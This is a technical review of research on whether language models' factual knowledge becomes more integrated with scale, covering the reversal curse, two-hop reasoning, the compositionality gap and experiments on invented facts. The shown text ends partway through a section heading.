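# Whether Factual Knowledge in Language Models Becomes More Integrated with Scale

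## What integrated knowledge means and how it is measured

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text, and in doing so they pick up a great deal of factual knowledge. This knowledge is often uneven, in that a model may answer one question correctly and fail another that depends on the same fact. Researchers have not settled whether the unevenness shrinks as developers build larger models and train them on more text. The answer bears on forecasts that future systems will hold one unified model of the world, and it depends partly on the kind of unevenness and the kind of growth in question.

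The rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester in August 1991. There are at least four ways to ask a model about this fact:

- forwards: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"
- in reverse: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"
- reworded: "Where was Oasis's first show?"
- together with a second fact: "In which city is the club where Oasis played their first gig?"

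The first three come from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on facts from Wikipedia. A model that answers the forward question but misses the reverse one shows a reversal failure, which researchers often call the "reversal curse": having learned "A is B", it cannot produce A when asked about B. Paraphrase consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. The last question on the list is a two-hop question, which requires two facts (where the gig took place, and where that club is) joined by an item that the question never names. That item, here the Boardwalk club, is the bridge entity. In "Who is the spouse of the singer of Imagine?" the bridge entity is John Lennon.

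### Facts, answers and scale

In most of this research, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Oasis, *played their first gig at*, the Boardwalk club). The choice of subject is partly a convention. Calderon and colleagues treat the item that comes first in the source text as the subject, so "forwards" means the order in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data, and "in reverse" means the opposite order.

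Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without search, documents or tools. The model may answer directly or write out reasoning first, which researchers call thinking or chain of thought. The difference matters a good deal for two-hop questions. A model that thinks can write down "the Boardwalk club" and then answer an ordinary question about the club, while a model that answers directly has to find the bridge entity and use it within its internal computation.

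Scale means the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute grows roughly with the product of parameters and tokens. More parameters give the model more room to store facts. More text may add new facts, or it may repeat old ones in other wordings and in the opposite order, and these may affect unevenness differently.

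Studies also need a rule for when a model "knows" a fact. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding from recall. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its training text. To test this, they give the model the Wikipedia article up to the point where the Boardwalk appears and ask for the rest. Recall means answering ordinary questions about the fact. They count a fact as known only if the model passes all four of their questions, which are a forward and a reverse question in two phrasings each. The model tries each question eight times, and most of its gradable answers must be right. For encoding, success on either of two prompts is enough. Other studies count a fact as known after one correct answer to one forward question. A model will seem to know many more facts under this looser rule, and the share of them that it fails to use will also differ.

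### Understanding as connection

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing facts from understanding a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining but knows very little about why it is raining or what rain is. Understanding quantum mechanics or the US Civil War, by contrast, requires grasping how the separate facts fit together. Jonathan Kvanvig, whom the entry discusses, describes what is grasped as "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, calls the understanding of a whole topic objectual understanding, as opposed to propositional understanding, which a single sentence can express. On such views, however many facts someone knows about the band Oasis, they do not understand its history if they cannot relate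 those facts to one another.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to AI. The most basic kind of understanding they attribute to language models is connecting many descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation. Their main example is a pattern of activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. They add that models also keep cruder mechanisms, such as verbatim memory. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) gives a rival, purely behavioural account, which defines a domain as a set of questions and understanding the domain as answering them satisfactorily. The two accounts differ on a model that answers every question about Oasis correctly by drawing on a separate memorised entry for each. That model has full understanding under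 the behavioural definition, but someone who looks for connections would want to know how it produces its answers.

### Storage, access and use

Separating three senses of "integrated" makes that disagreement easier to handle. Storage is integrated if the model stores a fact once and uses that one copy for every purpose. Access is integrated if the model can recall the fact directly, whichever part of it a question mentions. Use is integrated if the model applies the fact consistently after thinking.

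Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show that storing information doesn't guarantee access to it. In the early 1980s hackers prized "reverse phone books", which listed numbers in order with the name beside each. An ordinary phone book contains the same information, but anyone who wants to learn whose number 545-3899 is must read through hundreds of pages. Human memory can behave similarly. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, who says at once that Beatrice Ogden is the person in apartment 23-H but cannot come up with a name when asked who lives there. They conclude that a description of what Jack knows has to specify the circumstances in which he can access it. Failing to recall a fact in one direction therefore doesn't prove that a mind lacks it. Elga and Rayo leave the mechanism open, including whether an answer was stored in advance or produced when needed.

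Plain questions with direct answers, such as the four about Oasis, provide evidence about access. Asking the same questions with thinking allowed provides evidence about use, as does checking whether a model's answers about related claims agree with one another. Neither kind of test settles how the model stores the fact, so researchers have to examine or alter its internals to find out. If they edited a model's weights so that it placed Oasis's first gig in a different club, its answers to the reverse question and the two-hop question should also change if storage is integrated, but not if the model stores the facts as separate entries.

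Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use another internal test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small model on artificial facts, then copied its internal representation of a bridge entity from one context into a question where the same entity had arisen in another way. Early in training, the swap usually made the model answer wrongly. Later the model could still answer correctly after the swap, and around the same time it began to answer new two-hop questions. This suggests that a consistent representation of the bridge entity helps, but it was not enough. The model still failed whenever the second fact had appeared in training only by itself and never as the second step of a two-hop example.

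Models also seem able to answer questions about a fact in both directions without storing it as a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal failure to varying degrees by making the model predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They compared the model's internal states when it gave the forward and the reverse answer. The states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from certain pairs of different facts. They take this to mean that the model stored two separate entries, though the entries could still be linked in a way that a linear classifier cannot detect.

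The gap between encoding and access has the longest experimental history. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. If each biography appeared in only one form, a model could learn the sentences yet score zero on ordinary questions about the same people. In a companion paper with the same main title (2023), models retrieved a stored attribute very well but struggled to judge whether it was even or odd, or which of two people had the greater value, unless they wrote out their reasoning during both training and testing.

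### The compositionality gap

For two-hop questions the usual measure is the compositionality gap: among the questions whose two single facts the model knows, the share it still answers wrongly. As a formula,

gap = (questions with both facts known but the wrong final answer) ÷ (questions with both facts known).

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), researchers wrote 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and asked three small models the single questions and the combined question for each chain.

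| Model | First fact correct | Second fact correct | Combined question correct, wording 1 | Combined question correct, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

With the first wording, the gap is 40% for the Qwen model and 45% for the Gemma model. A typical mistake was to answer "Denmark", the bridge, when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Changing the wording changed the Gemma model's result on four chains, since it solved 11 with each wording but only nine with both. With 20 chains, each one moves the gap by five percentage points, so these figures can only illustrate the measure. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found an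 almost total gap. The models they trained answered 97% of single questions about invented people correctly, but only about 1% of two-hop questions about them.

A model can answer both the Eiffel Tower and Oasis questions through a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the intermediate fact. Many texts mention the Eiffel Tower and Paris together, so a model can reach "Paris" without passing through France. Oasis formed in Manchester, and a model might answer "Manchester" for that reason alone, even if it has learned nothing about the Boardwalk. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove shortcuts by dropping every question whose first item and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also removed cases in which the model could guess the answer from part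 of the question. Success rates were about a third of those on comparable questions without these precautions. Shortcuts can also affect trends, because more training text will tend to contain more passages that mention both the first item and the answer. The measured gap could therefore narrow with more data even if the model became no better at combining facts.

### Two readings of "fewer failures"

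The claim that failures shrink with scale can refer either to overall accuracy (the share of all two-hop questions the model gets right) or to the gap among facts the model already knows. These two measures can change quite differently, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 1,000 two-hop questions. A small model has learned both facts behind 200 of them and fails 80 of those, a gap of 40%. A large model has learned both facts behind 800 and fails 320, also a gap of 40%. Assume for simplicity that neither model guesses correctly when it lacks either fact, and that the large model has learned everything the small one has.

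| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both facts known | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, answered wrongly | 80 | 320 |
| Compositionality gap | 40% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy on 1,000 questions | 12% | 48% |
| Failures on the 200 pairs that both models know | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Failures on the 600 pairs that only the large model knows | – | 280 (47%) |

Overall accuracy quadruples, and users will notice the improvement. But all of it appears to come from knowing more single facts, since overall accuracy here is the share of questions for which the model knows both facts, multiplied by one minus the gap. On this reading, scale has added knowledge without making it more integrated.

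In the last two rows, the large model fails half as often as the small one on the 200 questions for which the small model already knew both facts. Its average failure rate stays at 40% because it has also learned 600 new pairs of facts, and it fails on 47% of those. The old pairs contribute 5 percentage points to the overall gap and the new ones contribute 35. The new pairs are presumably harder because they are rarer. A model with little capacity learns the famous facts first, and the obscure ones come later, from fewer mentions.

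Some evidence suggests that rarity has this effect, at least for single facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. OpenAI's GPT-5 encoded 98% of the popular facts and 91% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 78% of the popular ones but only 53% of the rare ones. A model that encodes more rare facts therefore encodes more facts that it has trouble recalling, so its average failure rate may hold steady or even rise while it gets better at recalling any given fact.

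Yang and colleagues call it "misleading" to compare models on different sets of known facts. They compute the success rate only on questions whose single facts every compared model knows. In the example, these are the 200 shared pairs, on which the gap falls from 40% to 20%. This is the better measure of whether the same knowledge becomes more integrated. But the shared set can contain only what the weakest model knows, so it consists mostly of famous facts and shrinks each time someone adds a weaker model to the comparison. It leaves out the rare facts, which now account for most of the large model's failures. For a claim about a model's knowledge as a whole, the 47% matters as much as the 20%.

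The choice of denominator can reverse the direction of a trend. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) takes the term "compositionality gap" from earlier work by Press and colleagues. It formally defines the gap as a proportion of all examples, but plots it as a proportion of the examples whose single steps the model got right. In the invented example, the gap grows from 8% to 32% by the first definition and stays the same by the second.

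### Comparing models of different sizes and generations

Developers release models in families of several sizes and replace each family after a year or so, so comparing an old model with a new one confounds scale with everything else the developer changed. Google's open Gemma models are a convenient case because Google has published each model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. The figures below combine the report on *Gemma 2* (2024) with Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

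| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | SimpleQA score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 8 | 5.3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 13 | 9.2 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 12 | 6.3 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 14 | 10.0 | 89.0 |

The newer 27-billion-parameter model scores about 33 points higher than the older one on MATH, but their SimpleQA scores differ by less than one point. Scale explains little of the gain in mathematics, since the models are the same size and the newer one was trained on only 8% more tokens. Google DeepMind also added images and more non-English text to the training data, and changed the architecture so that most layers process only nearby text. It reworked post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model to follow instructions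 and reward it for good answers, with particular attention to mathematics and reasoning. Attributing the difference between the old 9-billion model and the new 12-billion one to size would therefore be badly wrong for mathematics and perhaps roughly right for factual recall. It is hard to predict how large the error would be for two-hop questions, which draw on both recall and something like reasoning.

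Comparing models within one generation helps, but it does not isolate the effect of parameter count. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it was also trained on seven times as much text. Comparing the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models comes closest to isolating parameter count, because the larger model was trained on only a sixth more text. Every Gemma 3 model was also trained partly by distillation, which means imitating another model's word predictions, so what a small model knows depends on that teacher model as well as its own size and data.

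Proprietary models are worse in this respect because their developers seldom disclose parameter counts or training data. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller gap in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini than in GPT-4o, and noted that the reason was hard to determine. o4-mini's reasoning may explain the difference, but the two models could differ in many other ways.

Some studies have cleaner designs, which vary either model size or the amount of training text and hold the other fixed. Karmim and colleagues trained three sizes of one model on the same invented biographies. Yang and colleagues followed a single model, OLMo 7B, through hundreds of checkpoints saved as it trained on more text. But the largest model in the first study has 774 million parameters and the one in the second has 7 billion, so both are much smaller than the systems that most forecasts are about.

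## Theory: why training can store a fact in pieces, and what scale should change

The clean comparisons involve small models, so expectations for larger ones rest partly on arguments about how training works. Theorists have traced both the reversal failure and the two-hop failure to features of the training objective and the network. Some of these features stay the same at any model size, while others matter less as the training text grows.

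### Why learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

Nearly all large language models learn by next-token prediction. The model reads text from left to right and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up a penalty for each token. For the sentence "A is B", it contains the penalty −log p(B | A), which is large if the model gives B a low probability after A, but no term that depends on p(A | B). Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, proposed this missing term as a cause of the reversal failure. One of their models scored 0% on reverse questions after learning invented facts by next-token prediction, and 88% after learning them by filling in blanks.

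In a very small model, strengthening the link from A to B does little to strengthen the link from B to A. Some transfer is possible because a model uses the same weights for every question, and with enough transfer the missing term might not matter.

Suppose the model represents each item, such as a band or a club, by a random vector of length 1 with *d* components. Its only weights are a *d* × *d* matrix W. Given one item x, it scores each possible next item y as

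score(y | x) = xᵀ W y

and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Let a stand for Oasis and b for the Boardwalk. One training step on "Oasis, Boardwalk", with step size η, changes the matrix by

ΔW = η a (b − m)ᵀ

where m is the average of all the item vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Early in training, if there are many items, their vectors nearly cancel out and m is close to zero. Without it, the two scores change as follows:

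- forward (Boardwalk given Oasis): η aᵀ(a bᵀ)b = η (a·a)(b·b) = η
- reverse (Oasis given Boardwalk): η bᵀ(a bᵀ)a = η (a·b)²

For random vectors, (a·b)² averages 1/*d*, so the reverse score gains about 1/*d* for each unit the forward score gains. With *d* = 1,000, training that raises the forward score by 10 units multiplies the odds of "Boardwalk" by about 22,000. It raises the reverse score by about 0.01, which improves the odds of "Oasis" by about 1%. Even that overstates the benefit, because the same training shifts the reverse score of any other item c by (a·b)(b·c) per unit. These shifts are also around 1/*d* in size and can have either sign, so the gain for "Oasis" is no larger than the random changes in the scores of other items.

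Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a more general result for this kind of model. In their set-up, all pairs but one appear in both orders, which gives the model a chance to learn that the orders go together. If *d* is large, the forward loss can still become arbitrarily small while the reverse loss for the remaining pair stays high. They also proved that, as a one-layer transformer trains, the forward probability approaches 1 and the reverse probability never exceeds that of a random guess.

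These models are much simpler than real ones. In the one-matrix version, each item is a single token, the relation between the items is missing, and the vectors never change. Real models learn their vectors, and a band and a club that often occur together may end up with similar ones. If a·b were 0.3, the reverse score would gain 0.09 for each forward unit instead of 0.001. But other Manchester bands would probably also have vectors similar to the Boardwalk's, so their scores would rise by about as much. The model would then favor Manchester bands in general without singling out the right one. The arithmetic also implies that the reverse gain of 1/*d* gets smaller as the model gets wider.

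### Word order or missing logic

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal failure as one case of a broader problem. The probability of seeing two items together can be written in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B)

If the probabilities are consistent, the two products are equal. Left-to-right training fits only the first, so a model can fit it perfectly and still estimate p(A | B) badly. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders, and Kitouni and colleagues say a model suffers from the factorization curse if its probabilities in some other order disagree with those in the order it trained on.

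In principle, one can compute the reverse answer from the forward probabilities. By Bayes' rule, p(A | B) equals p(B | A) p(A) / p(B), so one could ask the forward question about every band and compare the results. This is like finding a number's owner by reading through a phone book, but a model that answers directly has no opportunity to do such a search.

The account explains why some obvious remedies fail. Reversing the order of all tokens in the training text would turn "Boardwalk club" into "club Boardwalk", which doesn't help a model produce the name in its normal form. The reversal has to keep names intact. Hiding a fixed share of tokens and training the model to restore them also works poorly, since a name may be longer than the hidden stretch. Kitouni and colleagues instead hid a randomly varying share, from none of the text to all of it. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on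 an artificial lookup task, and from 0% to 68% when the model had to name invented people from their birth dates.

Kitouni and colleagues also conclude that scale does not solve the problem, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from one model, Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on Wikipedia passages. It answered 21% of forward questions and about 5% of reverse ones correctly. A left-to-right model with 100 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 14% and about 4%. The models differ in earlier training as well as size, and one comparison at 7 billion parameters cannot show what happens at much larger scales. Mistral's reverse accuracy was about the same before fine-tuning, which they think may be because its original training text already included some of the facts in the other order.

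Training a model to restore hidden words can teach it a fact in both directions, and Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to recover A from a B on its right, whereas the reverse question puts B on the left. In their one-layer model, this training still helps with the reverse question because the weight linking B to A is the same wherever B appears. Position affects only attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. But the weight from B to A is still separate from the weight from A to B, and training strengthens both only because it hides each name in turn. This fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that models which answer in both directions seem to store two entries.

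Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* that models can learn what a relation means, rather than only memorising sentences, and still fail when a question reverses the order of the text. For a model trained on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires knowing that father and son are inverses, but the answer still comes after A, as in the training text. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the text, but the answer has to come after B. Under suitable conditions, small models trained on invented families correctly answered more than 95% of the "son" kind of question, but they did far worse whenever a question reversed the order of the names. Friendship, which has no separate inverse to learn, showed the same drop. The gap almost disappeared for facts that the text gave in both orders, such as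 "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A".

"Order" here means the order of names within a sentence, not the order in which training presents documents. The result is consistent with Kitouni and colleagues' account of the cause. It conflicts with the view that the reversal failure proves a model has not grasped the relation. However, the evidence comes from small models and template sentences, and Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not test the gap between forward and reverse questions in a model with ordinary pretraining.

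If models can learn the rule, we might expect them to use it to fill in the missing reverse link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen without any reversed sentences in the training data. The argument relies on the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method, to find simple solutions. In the paper's one-layer transformer, a simple solution is one whose weight matrix has a small nuclear norm, a standard measure of a matrix's complexity.

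Take one couple, Alice and Bob, and write down the strength of each link, leaving out the relation words and all other names:

| | To Alice | To Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | *t* | 1 |

"Alice's husband is Bob" requires a link from Alice to Bob, and statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" require a link from each name to itself. No sentence determines *t*, the reverse link from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if *t* is 0 and 2 if *t* is 1, so the simplest matrix, the one with the lowest norm, includes the reverse link. Without the statements about each name, the self-links would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + *t*, so the simplest matrix would omit the reverse link.

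The full proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". In an experiment with a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model, adding such statements raised success on reverse questions from near zero to about 50%. So processing text from left to right does not make the reversal failure unavoidable. But training on husbands alone did not produce the reverse links, even in a model that had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text.

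### Why the second fact may be in the wrong layer

The one-matrix model also fails at two-hop questions. If it learns that A leads to B and B leads to C, its matrix is roughly abᵀ + bcᵀ. The score of C given A is then b·c + a·b, the sum of two small random numbers, which is no higher on average than the score of an unrelated item. Applying the matrix twice gives C a score close to 1, because the first application turns a into roughly b and the second turns b into roughly c. A model that can use its store twice therefore needs only one copy of each fact to answer these questions.

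A transformer usually cannot return to an earlier layer to look up a second fact before it writes a token. It is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and information passes through the stack once, from bottom to top, for each token. To say directly which city contains the club where Oasis played their first gig, the model must retrieve the Boardwalk in some layer and then Manchester in a higher one. If the Boardwalk's location is stored only in a lower layer, that layer has already run by the time the model needs the fact.

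Suppose a model stores each fact once, in a layer chosen at random from L layers. The chance that the second fact is in a higher layer than the first is

(L − 1) / 2L

which is 25% for two layers, 45% for ten and 49.5% for a hundred. Extra layers therefore bring the success rate close to one half but never above it. Longer chains do worse. With many layers, all the facts are in the right order about one time in six for three hops and one in 24 for four.

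If the model stores each fact twice, in random layers, it can answer about five in six two-hop questions. If it stores one copy of every fact in an early layer and another in a late layer, it can answer all of them. A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't need the second copy, because the words it has written pass through the layers again from the beginning.

Real models can spread a fact over several layers, so one half is a baseline rather than an estimate. Still, there is direct evidence that timing matters. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) describes models that resolve the bridge entity in lower layers and answer the second question in upper ones. Feeding the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one often let models answer questions they had previously missed. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can itself make the bridge entity appear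 too late.

Ordinary text gives a model little reason to store a second copy of a fact, since a sentence that states a single fact needs only one. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on such sentences, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers learned mainly to convert it into output. The upper layers had no practice at looking up a fact about an entity that the lower layers had just retrieved. When the researchers gave the lower and upper halves the same weights, in effect applying one store twice, the model could also combine facts it had seen only separately.

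### The cost of storing and learning combinations

The extra storage that second copies require can be measured. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares how many bits of information a model would need to store for each of three ways to answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Naming one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so for 1,000 people with 17 relations each, the totals are roughly as follows, not counting the names themselves.

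| What the model stores | Bits | New two-hop questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once, for use at either step | 170,000 | Any pair of known facts |
| Each fact twice, once for each step | 340,000 | Pairs in which training used each fact at the same step |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million | None |

Allen-Zhu and Li had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues trained models of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people and checked which row best matched this limit. When the models answered directly, the second row matched best. They could answer questions that combined familiar steps in new ways, but failed when a question needed a fact at a step where training had never used it. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they stored more than the second row would allow and approached the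 efficiency of the first row.

This is only moderate evidence for second copies. The models reached about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and the test depends on both the 2-bit limit and the three storage schemes. Attempts to read the bridge entity from the models' internal states also failed, even in models that combined facts correctly.

Memorising one two-hop answer takes about as much space as copying one fact, so a second copy of a fact saves space once the training text contains at least two different two-hop statements that use the fact as their second step. Famous facts will easily meet this threshold, but an obscure fact may never appear in such a statement. When Johnston and colleagues gave each person only four relations, some very small models filled their capacity with separate two-hop answers and had no room left to learn the single facts that would have made those answers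 unnecessary. More parameters should help in that situation.

The amount of practice also matters. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on all the single facts about 500 invented people, plus a varying number of practice questions. In the larger of their two datasets, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new ones, while three-hop questions took ten times as many and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. In the smaller dataset, they took five and 20 times as many. Longer questions needed more practice because they have more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-step paths from each person and 160,000 four-step paths. With only one relation allowed at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough even for four hops.

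Introducing easier questions first cut the four-hop requirement from 100 times the base amount to five. Yao and colleagues found that the need for more data persisted in models of up to 770 million parameters. They also proved a lower limit on the number of layers L for *k* hops:

L ≥ *k* / (8*pd*H)

where *p* is the number of bits of precision, *d* the width and H the number of attention heads (parallel attention units in each layer). The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the person the question starts from. With 16-bit numbers, the smallest GPT-2 model has a denominator of about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle chains of up to about a million hops. It establishes that longer chains eventually need more depth, but it sets no useful minimum for any realistic question.

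### What should change with scale

One argument for optimism is that a model with limited capacity benefits from compressing what it learns, and storing facts in an integrated way is a form of compression. By Johnston and colleagues' figures, two copies of each fact take about an eighth of the space of separate answers. But the pressure to compress depends on the amount of training text per parameter. Developers usually increase both text and parameters, but in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, parameters grow faster than text from the smallest model to the largest, so the pressure weakens.

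A second argument is that more text contains more versions of each fact. If 5% of the sentences about a fact put it in reverse order, a fact with ten mentions has a 40% chance of at least one reversed mention, and a fact with 100 mentions has a 99% chance. Similar reasoning applies to two-hop statements. Failures on facts a smaller model already knew should therefore become rarer, even though the training method has the same bias. But more text can exceed a model's capacity. In the invented-family experiments of Zhu, Liu and colleagues, accuracy on "son" questions fell below 5% when the text described many more families and the model stayed the same size. Deeper models recovered much of the lost accuracy.

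Extra layers give the model more chances to finish one lookup before it needs the next, and more places to store second copies of facts. But if each fact remains in a single random layer, adding layers only raises the chance that two lookups can happen in the right order toward one half.

One argument against scale making knowledge more integrated is that a large model has enough spare capacity to memorise the answers it sees in training without learning to combine facts. Johnston and colleagues found that the gap between performance on training questions and on new ones usually grew with the number of parameters, although it closed almost completely for the largest model trained on the smallest population. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports that, when the task is to infer missing links in an artificial network of facts, models larger than the best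 size may overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. At the best size, each parameter supported at most about 0.008 bits of information relevant to the reasoning, roughly 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter that models can memorise.

The other objection is that adding parameters does not add a training signal that the text lacks. Next-token prediction rewards the reverse answer only if the text contains it, and learning single facts never rewards storing a copy of them in a higher layer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed completely when they learned the two invented facts from separate documents, but had some success when the same document contained both. Combining steps can be hard even when no recall is needed. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, found that models with 8 billion parameters,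 trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably answer simple two-hop questions about facts in the prompt.

Ma and colleagues' result limits this objection, since a preference for simple solutions can create links that no sentence states. How often ordinary text creates the right conditions is unknown. The accounts make different predictions about direct answers, depending on which part of scale grows while the others stay fixed:

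| Account | More parameters (same layers) | More text | More layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right training causes the reversal failure | No gain; the reverse score gains even less in wider models | Gains for facts that the text states in both orders | No gain |
| Training prefers simple solutions, which can include reverse links | No gain from size alone | Gains if the text also links each name to itself | No prediction; the proof covers one layer |
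| Two-hop answers need the second fact in a higher layer | Room for second copies, but little reason to store them | Gains for facts that the text uses as a second step | With single copies, success approaches one half |
| The number of combinations limits multi-hop learning | Little gain | Gains, but each hop beyond the second needs about 4 to 10 times as many examples | Necessary for longer chains |
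| Spare capacity goes to memorisation | More known facts, and often a wider gap on new combinations | A narrower gap, until the model runs out of room | No clear prediction |

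## Experiments on invented facts

Testing these predictions on real facts is difficult because researchers seldom know which sentences a model was trained on. A model that correctly names the first woman in space may have worked backwards from "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", or its training data may have included a sentence that puts the description first. If the people are invented, researchers write every sentence about them, so they can teach a model one form of a fact, leave out the others, and check whether the model produces those too. If it does, it cannot have memorised those forms from its training text.

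Researchers teach models invented facts either by fine-tuning a released model on a few thousand short documents or by training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning takes little compute and works with large models, but it is brief, and researchers cannot control what the model learned earlier. Training from scratch lets them control every sentence the model sees, but it usually means small models and template text. Both designs are good at establishing causes because researchers can change one feature of the text or the training objective and hold the rest fixed. They are weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, in which a model meets each fact in varied contexts scattered through trillions of tokens.

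### Facts taught in one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the reversal failure its usual name. They used GPT-4 to make up celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always put the name first and thirty always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences work either way round. Each fact came in 30 wordings for each order. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the resulting 3,600 sentences and tested it with new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

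| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly a matter of marking, because reproducing a description word for word is harder than reproducing a name.

Berglund and colleagues compared model sizes by measuring the probability each model gave to the correct name and to a random wrong name after the matching description. The table gives log-probabilities averaged over three training runs. Values closer to zero mean a more likely name.

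| Parameters | Correct name | Random wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.6 | −10.0 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.4 | −9.6 |
| 175 billion | −13.6 | −13.4 |

One run of the largest model gave values near −19 for both names, which lowers its averages. The largest model has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest but showed no more sign of having learned the reverse. In 11 of the 12 runs the correct name was slightly less likely than the wrong one, though no single run showed a statistically significant difference. The team chose its training settings on the smallest model, which might have put the larger ones at a disadvantage. But reverse accuracy also stayed near zero across a range of settings for Llama-1 7B, an open model from Meta, and when the team increased the number of training examples to 40,000.

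The failure also occurred with questions and answers. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering 1,100 questions. Some models were trained on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and others on "Answer with this answer when you see this question". For 1,000 of the questions, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80% if the instructions put the question first and below 7% if they put the answer first.

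All these experiments used fine-tuning, which the team chose over pretraining because of cost. In the same year, Allen-Zhu and Li found the same complete failure in models they had trained from scratch. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's answers, and found that examples with the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples with the reverse order. So brief fine-tuning is probably not the cause of the failure.

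### The same facts in the prompt

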